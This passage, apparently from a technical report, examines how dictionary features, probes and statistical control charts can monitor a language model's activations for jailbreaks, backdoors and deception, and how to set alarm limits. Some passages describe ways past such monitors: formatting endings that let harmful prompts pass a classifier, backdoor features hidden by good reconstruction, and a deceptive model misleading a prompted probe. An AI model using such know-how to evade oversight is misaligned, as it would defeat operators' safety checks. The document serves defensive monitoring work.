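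With few labelled examples, a prompted probe did best. The monitor adds a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and probes the activation just before the model would answer. In each of four tests on a different language or conversation format, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary ones, while dictionary probes did worse in two. However, the model has to read the whole conversation again. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, this takes about 30 times as many multiplications as running the example dictionary on every token. Tillman and Mossing also warn that the question could trigger a deceptive model to mislead the monitor. A probe or dictionary that uses the original activations avoids this risk.

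### A dictionary in production

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a commercial use of dictionary features. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal data such as names and addresses from messages to its AI agents. A separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B processes each message, a dictionary with 32,768 features encodes the model's activations, and a classifier labels each token. To avoid training on customers' private information, Goodfire trained the classifiers on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones.

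Classifiers that used features lost less accuracy on real messages than those that used raw activations, and Rakuten deployed the feature-based ones. Goodfire suggests that its results may differ from earlier ones because of the unusually large change from synthetic to real data, the Japanese text and the smaller dictionary. The features had no advantage when the training data was only in English.

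Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in a favourable result, but it reports that a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did at least as well as the dictionary. That model found as many pieces of personal data when the boundaries had to match exactly, and more when partial matches counted. The dictionary therefore beat other probes but not the best simple alternative. Goodfire estimates that its method costs 10 to 500 times less than asking a large language model to check each message, but a probe on raw activations would save about as much.

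These are supervised classifiers for a known target. The system never runs the decoder, so it doesn't compute a reconstruction error at all.

### Can an operator trust a low error?

A dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well without learning the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this on artificial activations with 100 numbers each, built from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some features were active far more often than others. The dictionaries had the right total number of features and the right average number active at a time.

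All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK dictionary recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them. The other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

A low reconstruction error shows only that some combination of the dictionary's directions fits the activation. Suppose a rare true feature points along (0.8, 0.6), and the dictionary has learned only the common directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the rare feature fires with a strength of 5, the activation is (4, 3). The dictionary rebuilds it perfectly as 4 of the first feature and 3 of the second. If the rare feature belongs to a backdoor, the error alarm misses it, and the list of active features looks harmless.

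Detection is still possible, because an error alarm only needs anomalous activations to fit worse than ordinary ones. The directions in a factory's PCA model need not match physical causes either, and Q can still reveal a broken sensor. But the operator can't infer from a good reconstruction score that anomalies will fit worse. In real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary whose directions had to stay close to random starting points explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. The operator would have to test both on known anomalies to learn which makes the better alarm.

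### Explaining an alarm

Factory engineers often follow an alarm with a contribution plot, which shows how much each sensor added to the alarm statistic. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) splits Q into one squared term per sensor:

$$Q = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Suppose three pressure gauges normally agree, and the model keeps only the component in which all three rise together. One gauge breaks and reads 3 while the others read 0. The model rebuilds all three readings as 1, so their contributions to the squared error are 4, 1 and 1. The broken gauge has the largest contribution, but a third of the total comes from healthy ones. Engineers call this smearing, and *Root-KGD* (2024) describes a method that reduces it by correcting the readings one sensor at a time. *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics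 in Manufacturing Systems* (2018) notes that contribution plots are popular because they need no prior knowledge of faults, but that they may identify the wrong sensors when several fail together. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) sets a separate limit for each contribution to T² and Q.

A dictionary makes similar plots possible for a language model, with features in place of sensors. In the earlier energy example, the plot would show that one rare feature supplied 9.2 of the total score of 19.5. The plot should compare feature strengths with their normal values, not just list the active features. Chen and colleagues found that, within the same group, safe and unsafe inputs mostly activated the same features, but at different strengths.

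Reconstruction error is the hardest dictionary score to explain in this way. It measures what the features don't reconstruct, so it doesn't divide into contributions from named features. It divides only into the 4,096 numbers of the error vector, which people usually can't interpret. An operator who chooses a dictionary for its readable features loses most of that benefit by using the error as the alarm.

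A dictionary can do more to explain an alarm from a linear probe. With probe weights $w$ and error vector $e$, the weighted sum splits exactly:

$$w^{\top}x = w^{\top}b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,w^{\top}d_i + w^{\top}e$$

If a probe gives a prompt a score of 5.0, a feature for malware might contribute 3.6, the other features and the constant 0.6, and the error vector 0.8. The operator can see the main reason for the alarm and how much of the score the dictionary doesn't explain. Rahman's InterpGuard lists the strongest features on a flagged prompt, but a strong feature may have little effect on the probe.

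Such explanations can expose flaws in a detector. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting instructions that pushed their classifier towards "harmless", because such instructions were more common in the harmless training prompts. They added each of three endings in this style to 300 harmful prompts, and almost all of the 900 resulting prompts passed as harmless, even with the classifier that used raw activations. Phrases found by examining the raw classifier, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective.

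Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a test for AI-written text. Using a dictionary feature, they discovered that the AI texts in the data usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly, so the dictionary made the flaw easier to find but wasn't essential.

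### When to use one

To detect a known danger, an operator with good labelled examples should start with a linear probe on raw activations. If examples are scarce and there is enough compute for the model to read the text a second time, a prompted probe is worth trying. Dictionary features are worth testing when the training data differs greatly from real traffic, as it did at Rakuten, but they should also be compared with a small fine-tuned model.

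Mahalanobis distance and a mixture of Gaussians are the sensible first choices for detecting unknown dangers. A dictionary should be added only if it catches known anomalies that they miss, without raising the total false alarm rate. The group-specific error of Chen and colleagues is a better candidate for that test than plain reconstruction error because more evidence supports it.

Using a dictionary only to explain alarms is easier to justify. If a simpler detector flags 1% of traffic and the dictionary runs only on that 1%, the average computation it adds falls from about 3% of the model's own to about 0.03%. Even this small amount is wasted if nobody reads the explanations, or if the dictionary was trained on a different version of the model and reconstructs the current version's ordinary activations poorly.

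## Where should the alarm limit be set, and how many false alarms follow?

If a model receives a million prompts a day, a limit that flags 1% of them produces 10,000 alarms a day, and nearly all of them may be false. Factory engineers set their limits in two phases. In Phase I, they collect readings from normal operation, remove any faulty periods and calculate the limit. In Phase II, they compare each new reading with that fixed limit.

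Cleaning the Phase I data can take several rounds. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with 20 groups of measurements, two of which exceed the T² limit. When the engineer removes those two and recalculates, a third group exceeds the new limit. The chapter recommends investigating the cause of each odd group. A chatbot's operator has good reason to do the same, because harmless prompts in rare languages may score high, and deleting them from the data will lead to a false alarm the next time a user writes in one.

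Leaving attacks in the reference data can also set the limit too high. If 10 of 10,000 reference prompts are attacks with the highest scores in the set, a limit that flags the top 0.1% will sit at the level of those attacks and miss many similar ones. The operator should also set the limit using prompts that were not used to train the dictionary, because a dictionary tends to reconstruct its training data slightly better than new text.

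### Calculating a limit for Q

For PCA, engineers can calculate the limit for Q from a formula. SAS's *Computing SPE Control Limits*, part of the manual for a statistics package, gives two. The better-known one comes from Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) and uses the variances $\lambda_k$ of the reference data along the directions that the model leaves out. With $\theta_i = \sum_k \lambda_k^i$ and $h_0 = 1 - 2\theta_1\theta_3/(3\theta_2^2)$, the limit for a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ is:

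$$Q_\alpha = \theta_1\left[1 + \frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{2\theta_2 h_0^2}}{\theta_1} + \frac{\theta_2 h_0(h_0-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/h_0}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, so $z_\alpha$ is 2.33 when $\alpha$ is 1%. SAS uses $\alpha/2$ because its charts also have a lower limit, but an alarm for large errors needs only the upper one.

The other formula needs only the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of Q on the reference data. It treats Q as a chi-square variable, the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables, and rescales it to match $m$ and $v$:

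$$Q_\alpha = \frac{v}{2m}\,\chi^2_{h,\alpha}, \qquad h = \frac{2m^2}{v}$$

Suppose the model leaves out 200 directions, each with a variance of 0.5. Q then has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Both formulas give a limit of 124.7 for a 1% false alarm rate.

The Jackson and Mudholkar formula assumes that the residuals are roughly normal and that the engineer has enough data to estimate their variances well. The chi-square version assumes only that the distribution of Q has roughly a chi-square shape. An operator could apply either to a dictionary by using its error vectors in place of the PCA residuals, but the assumptions would probably not hold.

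### Why token errors break the formulas

Token errors can have a very long upper tail. Delisle and Tan found that under 2% of tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B had errors about 18 times as large as the rest. Suppose 99% of tokens have errors around 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the other 1% have errors around 1,800. The mean is then 117 and the standard deviation about 170. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chi-square formula gives a limit of about 1,300.

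That limit flags the whole 1% of tokens with large errors, ten times the intended rate. Errors on the other 99% could rise twelvefold without setting off an alarm.

Tokens in the same prompt are also related, since they share a topic, a language and much of their context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary that carries feature strengths forward from earlier tokens and reconstructs activations about as well as standard designs. Carrying strengths forward would hardly work if neighbouring tokens had unrelated features.

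Averaging token errors reduces noise less when the errors are positively correlated, so a limit that assumes independence produces more false alarms than expected. Suppose a prompt's score is the average of 100 token errors, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1, and a limit of 103 flags about 0.1% of ordinary prompts. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 4.6, and the same limit flags about a quarter of ordinary prompts.

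The error distribution also depends on token position, in ways that differ between parts of the model. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error on attention outputs was nearly flat after 100 tokens, while the error on MLP outputs peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. A single limit will therefore be too tight at some positions and too loose at others.

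### Using the reference scores directly

The operator can avoid these assumptions by giving each reference prompt one score and using a high quantile of those scores as the limit. *ContraLog* (2026), a detector for unusual computer logs, sets its limit at the 95th percentile of scores on normal sequences. A public chatbot would need a much higher percentile, because flagging 5% of a million normal prompts would produce 50,000 false alarms.

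A conformal p-value expresses the same idea as a probability. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study it for detectors trained only on normal data. Adapted to a score that is high for anomalies, with $n$ reference prompts, it is:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference prompts that score at least as high as } x}{n+1}$$

If 4 of 999 reference prompts score at least as high as a new prompt, the new prompt's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. Flagging every prompt with a p-value of at most 0.01 gives a false alarm rate of at most 1% on average, whatever the distribution of the scores. This guarantee holds only if new ordinary prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, so it no longer applies when traffic changes.

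With $n$ reference prompts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. If $n$ is 999, even the strangest prompt can't get a p-value below 0.001. An operator who wants one false alarm per 100,000 prompts needs at least 99,999 reference prompts. Splitting 1,000 prompts into a million tokens doesn't get around this limit, because tokens from the same prompt are not independent.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets, and each operator has just one. With 9,999 reference prompts and a target of 0.1%, the actual false alarm rate will be between about 0.05% and 0.17% for 95% of operators. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of operators, such as 90%, but a detector that uses them can miss more anomalies.

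An operator can try to limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than fix the false alarm rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of prompts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times the permitted share, divided by the number of prompts. It then flags that prompt and all those before it. The p-values all depend on the same reference set, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the main challenge in this setting. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the share of alarms that are false within the limit on average.

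It requires a lot of reference data, though. To flag 100 prompts in a million with at most 10% of the flags false, the 100th smallest p-value has to be 0.00001 or lower, which again takes at least 99,999 reference prompts. The attacks would also have to score higher than almost everything else.

### A million prompts a day

Suresh and colleagues report false alarms and detections at several limits for their energy score, which combines error and features. Each limit is a set number of standard deviations above the mean score on ordinary stories. They used layer 6 of their small GPT-2 and stories with typos in 80% of the words.

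| Limit | Ordinary stories flagged | Misspelled stories caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.7% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 100.0% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 98.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.2% | 88.6% |

The false alarm rates are close to those of a normal distribution, which would give 2.3% at two standard deviations and 0.1% at three. Simple stories from a single source are much more uniform than chat traffic, so an operator shouldn't expect such a good fit.

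Suresh and colleagues find the highest overall accuracy, 98.8%, with the alarm limit at two standard deviations. That figure gives equal weight to ordinary and misspelled stories, but attacks on a chatbot are rare. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks, this limit produces about 23,000 false alarms and catches nearly all the attacks, so 0.4% of the alarms are real. Raising the limit to three standard deviations reduces the false alarms to about 2,000 and catches 89 attacks, so 4% of the alarms are real.

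Even this is optimistic, because a well-written jailbreak is much harder to detect than a story with most of its words misspelled. With typos in only 20% of the words, the AUROC of the energy score was 0.815. The paper gives no detection rates at fixed limits for that test, but they can be estimated by assuming that the scores of both groups are normal with the same spread:

| Attacks as detectable as | Limit | False alarms a day | Attacks caught, of 100 | Alarms that are real |
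|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 80% of words | 2 | 23,000 | 100 | 0.4% |
| Typos in 80% of words | 3 | 2,000 | 89 | 4% |
| Typos in 20% of words (estimate) | 2 | 23,000 | 23 | 0.1% |
| Typos in 20% of words (estimate) | 3 | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |

Test sets with many attacks can hide this problem. *CT0* (2026) reports that 98.4% of a jailbreak detector's alarms were real. But the test had 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 harmless ones, and the detector flagged 14.8% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, our imaginary service would get about 148,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 0.1% of its alarms would be real. The service's actual false alarm rate would probably be lower, because the harmless requests in the test resembled attacks.

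For half of the alarms to be real, the detector can raise only one false alarm for each attack it catches. If it catches 50 of the 100 attacks, its false alarm rate can be no higher than 0.005%.

### From tokens to prompts

A dictionary gives an error for every token, so the chances of a false alarm multiply. If each token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit and the tokens are independent, the chance that a prompt of 1,000 ordinary tokens sets off an alarm is:

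$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} = 63\%$$

At the same limit, 10% of 100-token prompts raise an alarm, and practically all 10,000-token prompts do. Real tokens are correlated, which groups the false alarms into fewer prompts, but an operator has to measure how much this helps. It is simpler to combine the token errors into one score per prompt and set the limit using the scores of whole reference prompts. The operator should set separate limits for short and long prompts.

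The best way to combine token errors into a score depends on how many tokens an anomaly affects. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens whose errors are independent and average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how far three invented anomalies move each score. The units are standard deviations of one token's error, one 20-token average or the average over the full prompt.

| Anomaly | Highest token | Highest 20-token average | Average of all tokens |
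|---|---|---|---|
| One token, error up by 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 tokens in a row, error up by 20 | 2 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Every token, error up by 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6.3 |

The highest-error token in an ordinary prompt of this length is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a shift of 2 standard deviations would usually go unnoticed. Each score clearly detects only one of the three anomalies. A one-word backdoor trigger might resemble the first anomaly, a short harmful request in a long document the second, and an unusual writing style the third.

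Experiments with probes show how much the choice can matter. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The attacks were short requests placed before, after or between large amounts of code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
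|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Pooling doesn't explain the whole difference, because the probes also differ in how they score each token and the researchers set all the limits on short prompts. Setting the limit on long prompts would reduce the single-token method's false alarms, but it would miss more attacks. The results are still a reason to try a short moving average of a dictionary's errors before a plain average or maximum.

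Another option is quantile pooling, which averages only the token errors above a high threshold, such as the level that 1% of ordinary token errors exceed. *DiFR* (2025), which checks whether a provider is running a language model correctly, uses a version that sets all scores below the 99.99th percentile to zero and caps extreme ones. This version reliably detected a rare sampling bug in batches of 10,000 tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would need a lower percentile, because most prompts that short have no token above the 99.99th.

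An operator who doesn't know what kind of anomaly to expect can use several of these scores together. ContraLog rescales its average and maximum scores to make them comparable, combines them into one number and sets a single limit on it. *DiFA* (2026) instead trains a model to weight several kinds of pooling differently for each document.

### Several layers

Monitoring more layers also adds checks, which raises the overall false alarm rate. If each of 32 layers has a false alarm rate of 0.27% and their errors are independent, 8.3% of ordinary prompts will raise an alarm in at least one layer. To keep the total at 0.1%, the usual correction divides that rate by the number of layers, which allows each layer 0.003%.

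This correction limits the total false-alarm rate even if the layers are correlated, but it can be far stricter than necessary. Suresh and colleagues found that different layers mostly agreed about which stories had typos. If all 32 layers flagged the same ordinary prompts, no correction would be needed. The operator can allow for any amount of agreement by treating the smallest p-value across the layers as a new score and using another set of reference prompts to set its alarm limit.

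Combining layers helps most when they contain different information. Johnston and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour detector on questions about city populations. On Mistral 7B, its average AUROC was 0.864 on single layers and 0.987 when it combined them. On Llama 3.1 8B, both figures were 0.581. Adding a second dictionary at the same layer would probably help little, because Engels and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes tend to have large errors on the same tokens.

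### Watching a stream of prompts

Factory engineers also measure a monitor's average run length, which is the expected number of readings before it raises an alarm. As SAS explains, it should be long when nothing has changed and short after the process shifts. A false alarm rate of 0.27% gives one false alarm every 370 readings on average. At a million prompts a day, with one reading per prompt, that is one every 32 seconds.

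A limit on single readings is slow to detect a small but lasting change. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead. If $z_t$ is the latest score, in standard deviations above the mean, the chart updates a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The constant $k$ allows for ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit $h$. With $k = 0.5$, scores of 1.5, 0.2, 2.0 and 1.0 move the total from 0 to 1.0, 0.7, 2.2 and 2.7. None of these scores is remarkable alone, but together they bring the total more than halfway to a limit of 5.

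The table compares an ordinary limit with two CUSUM charts, assuming independent, normally distributed scores:

| Monitor | Prompts between false alarms | Prompts until it detects a lasting rise of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores, limit of 3 | 741 | 44 |
| CUSUM, $h = 5$ | about 940 | 10 |
| CUSUM, $h = 10$ | about 141,000 | 20 |

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, does much the same job. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit the method to Roberts in 1959. It updates an average with each new score:

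$$E_t = r z_t + (1-r)E_{t-1}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the average has a standard deviation of 0.23 on ordinary traffic. If the limit is three standard deviations, or 0.69, a single score of 5 does not trigger an alarm, because it moves the average by only 0.5. A lasting rise of 1 in the scores passes the limit after about 12 prompts.

These charts are a poor defence against a single jailbreak, since the model has already answered by the time enough evidence builds up. They are more useful when someone sends many variants of an attack from the same account and each variant scores slightly higher than normal. The operator needs a separate chart for each account, because 100 attacks spread over a million prompts would barely change the overall average. If each account's chart has a limit of 10, a million ordinary prompts produce about 7 false alarms in total.

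A chart of all traffic is better suited to detecting a changed model. If an unannounced update raises every score by one standard deviation, a CUSUM chart will signal within seconds, but it will also signal after a harmless change in users' habits. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing whether each observation is unusual given those before it, because conversations are not independent.

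The operator could also combine the conformal p-values from a batch of prompts into one test, but these p-values all depend on the same reference set, which can cause many false alarms. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. If the batch is three times as large as the reference set, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. They provide a corrected limit.

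CUSUM can also work within a long prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to the model's uncertainty at each token. Brief spikes do not set off the chart, but it detects the sustained rise caused by an adversarial suffix, a string an attacker adds to the end of a request. The last point where the running total was zero estimates where the suffix begins.

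An operator could apply the same chart to reconstruction errors after subtracting the error expected at each position. Without this subtraction, the chart's total would grow in every long prompt whose error naturally rises. The chart would also take some time to respond. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) calculates that even an ideal detector would need 1.3 tokens on average to detect the start of a false statement, and the paper's own detector is much slower.

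### How many alarms can people handle?

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) recommends that chemical plants average about one alarm per ten minutes at each control desk, and rates more than two as poor. Ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant recover. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and plants should spend less than 1% of their time in one.

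If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, a desk staffed day and night can handle 144 alarms a day. Our imaginary service would need about 15 such desks with the limit at three standard deviations and 160 with it at two. Reading a prompt may take less than ten minutes, but judging whether a long technical conversation is dangerous may take more.

Hiring more people solves only part of the problem, because staff who get too many alarms stop believing them and start ignoring them, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the example of the Milford Haven refinery, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion and fires of 1994. If only 1 alarm in 500 is real, as in the worst estimate above for a limit of three, reviewers could easily start ignoring alarms too.

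The operator can set the limit according to how many alarms the staff can handle. With one desk and a million prompts, the alarm rate can be 0.0144%, or 144 alarms, and setting such a limit takes at least 6,944 reference prompts. HSE also advises that every alarm should have a defined response. For a chatbot, this might be to block the answer, restrict the account or save the conversation for investigation. If nobody can say what should happen after a high reconstruction error, the operator should log it instead of sounding an alarm.

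Plants also look for "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. A chatbot might have the same problem if a business customer's unusual template raised the reconstruction error on thousands of prompts a day. Grouping these alarms into one would save a lot of work, but an attacker could hide in the group by copying the template.

### A cheap check followed by a costly one

Most of the flagged prompts don't need to reach a person. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language model trained to recognise harm. Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. For every million conversations,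 that is about 55,000 further checks and 500 refusals.

The benefit of a second check can be calculated from likelihood ratios, where each ratio is a check's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that if two checks make independent errors, their ratios multiply. At the limit of three standard deviations, the energy score has a ratio of 88.6 / 0.2 = 443 on heavily misspelled stories. If a second check catches 90% of the attacks it sees and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless prompts, its ratio is 90. The service would then get about 20 false alarms and 80 real ones a day, which one desk could handle.

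The gain disappears if both checks make the same mistakes, which may happen when they are the same model with two prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. It is therefore reasonable to follow a monitor of internal states with a model that reads the text.

A second check can't recover an attack that the dictionary never flagged. This is a reason to set the dictionary's limit lower than would be practical if people had to review every alarm. The table applies the same second check to the harder attacks, those as detectable as typos in 20% of the words:

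| Dictionary's limit | Prompts sent to the second check | Attacks confirmed, of 100 | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,000 | 55 | 1,480 |
| 2 | 23,000 | 21 | 230 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4 | 20 |

The right alarm limit depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When choosing their limits, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. An operator guarding against a rare but catastrophic attack might give missed attacks much more weight.

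For jailbreaks, the two checks work well together, because the dictionary measures unfamiliarity and the language model can judge whether the request is harmful. For backdoors and deception, a language model that reads only the text may dismiss a correct alarm, because a biography that triggers a backdoor looks harmless, and so does a false claim to have run tests. The second check would have to examine the deployed model's behaviour, for example by removing parts of the prompt to see whether the answer changes, or by comparing the claim with a log of what the deployed model did.

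## What happens when the traffic or the model changes?

An alarm threshold on reconstruction error is reliable only for the traffic and model on which the operator set it. Harmless changes can make it wrong, such as when users bring new topics, languages or file formats, or when the developer fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the model. The error can also be too high from the first day if the dictionary was trained on data unlike the service's traffic.

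The operator can tell a change in the model from a change in the traffic by measuring the error on a fixed set of ordinary prompts. If the error on these prompts rises after an update, the model has changed. If it stays the same while the error on live traffic rises, the traffic has changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applies the same logic to features by using one unchanged dictionary on Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on each of four tasks, so a shift in the features can't come from the dictionary.

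### New topics and languages

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how much worse a dictionary does on specialised text. They trained a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages and used a public one for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of variance that each dictionary left unexplained, which measures the average size of its error.

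| Text | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 28% | 33% |
| United Nations debates | 31% | 33% |
| Chemistry | 43% | 45% |
| Russian | 55% | 34% |

Russian nearly doubles the unexplained share for Qwen but barely changes it for Llama, perhaps because Llama's public dictionary was trained on more varied text. Operators therefore can't rely on a published list of problem languages and have to test each language on the dictionary they use. Such increases in error could cause many more false alarms. If ordinary prompts have an average error of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is 130, a 50% rise puts the average chemistry prompt at 150, well over the limit.

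The feature count, by contrast, rose on Qwen from 50 to 57 for Russian but fell to 47 for chemistry. An alarm on high counts would therefore react to the Russian text but not to the chemistry text, although both are harmless.

Some unfamiliar text barely changes reconstruction error. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) trained dictionaries for every layer of two chat models and compared held-out text from the training mix with Wikipedia articles. The unexplained share was 22.4% on the held-out text and 24.1% on Wikipedia for Llama 3.1 8B, and 13.2% and 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. This was a mild test, though, because nearly two thirds of the training mix came from the Pile, which contains Wikipedia.

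Reconstruction error can differ widely between languages even when each has its own dictionary. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) trained separate dictionaries on English and Chinese versions of the same spatial reasoning task for Qwen2.5-7B. The mean squared error was 0.136 in English and 0.798 in Chinese, almost six times as high, although the feature counts were similar. A single error threshold for both languages would either flag too many Chinese prompts or be far too loose for English ones.

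### A new version of the model

Early evidence on model updates was encouraging. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied dictionaries trained on a base model to the chat model made from it. They mainly measured how well the model still predicted text from the reconstructions. On Mistral 7B, the base model's dictionary did almost as well as one trained on the chat model.

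For an alarm, the error itself matters more than its effect on predictions, and the error changed a good deal. The table shows the mean squared error on text from the Pile:

| Model | Base dictionary, base model | Base dictionary, chat model | Chat dictionary, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,014 | 1,327 | 1,054 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 184 | 344 | 198 |
| Gemma 2B (first version) | 80 | 40,534 | 302 |

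An operator who kept the dictionary through the update would see the average error rise by 31% on Mistral, 87% on Qwen and about 500-fold on Gemma, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training. These figures exclude activations of extreme length, which the researchers set aside to get a clear comparison. Such activations are under 1% of the total and mostly occur on start-of-text markers and line breaks. With them included, the base dictionary's average error on Mistral's chat model was 724,350. The excluded tokens are therefore the most likely to trigger an alarm based on raw error.

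The base dictionary's error was 2,060 on Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, compared with 1,327 on the Pile. The chat dictionary's error also rose. A monitor that scores the model's answers therefore needs an error threshold set using such answers.

Researchers have since reused base dictionaries widely. Upadhyaya and Sikdar apply Google's dictionaries for the raw Gemma 2 9B to its chat version, citing confirmation from the dictionaries' makers. But how well dictionaries transfer can depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies Dream-7B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens rather than from left to right. The base dictionaries transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five of the layers tested, but at layer 27, the deepest, they disturbed its predictions noticeably more than dictionaries trained on that version did.

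A new model version can also be easier to reconstruct. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained on fine-tuned models had much lower errors and feature counts than those trained on the base models. An operator who installs such a dictionary and keeps the old limit will get fewer alarms and miss more anomalies. The lower error didn't make the features more useful, since the base models' dictionaries were far better at recognising AI-written text.

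Developers also commonly compress models, for example by pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied the original public dictionaries to models with half their weights set to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also considers how strong each weight's input usually is.

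| Model | Pruning | Variance unexplained | Feature count | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 1.1% | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 2.4% | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude | 7.7% | 4.5 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 26.7% | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 37.3% | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | magnitude | 53.3% | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that operators who use Wanda can keep their dictionaries at up to 50% pruning. That may be true for studying features, but the error on Gemma 3 more than doubled, so an alarm would need a new threshold. The second row raises another concern. The model's perplexity of 34,020 makes it practically useless, yet the dictionary still explains 97.6% of the variance with nearly the usual number of features. One possible reason is a dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan described, which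 would keep the overall error low whatever happened in the other directions.

### A dictionary trained on the wrong data

Sometimes the mismatch was there from the start. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for several open models on three kinds of text: the Pile, the web collection FineWeb, and text that each model generated from only a start marker. They then tested every dictionary on five datasets. The dictionaries trained on FineWeb generalised worse than the others, both in reconstruction and in how much they disturbed the model's predictions. Those trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on generated text. Knowing that a dictionary was trained on web text is therefore little help in predicting how it will behave on other data.

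An operator who doesn't know what a model was trained on could use text generated by the model as reference data, but rare languages and formats may be underrepresented, since only about 10% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary appeared as the first token of a sample. A model that already misbehaves could also reproduce its misbehaviour in the reference data. The researchers didn't test chat models, which are what most operators would monitor.

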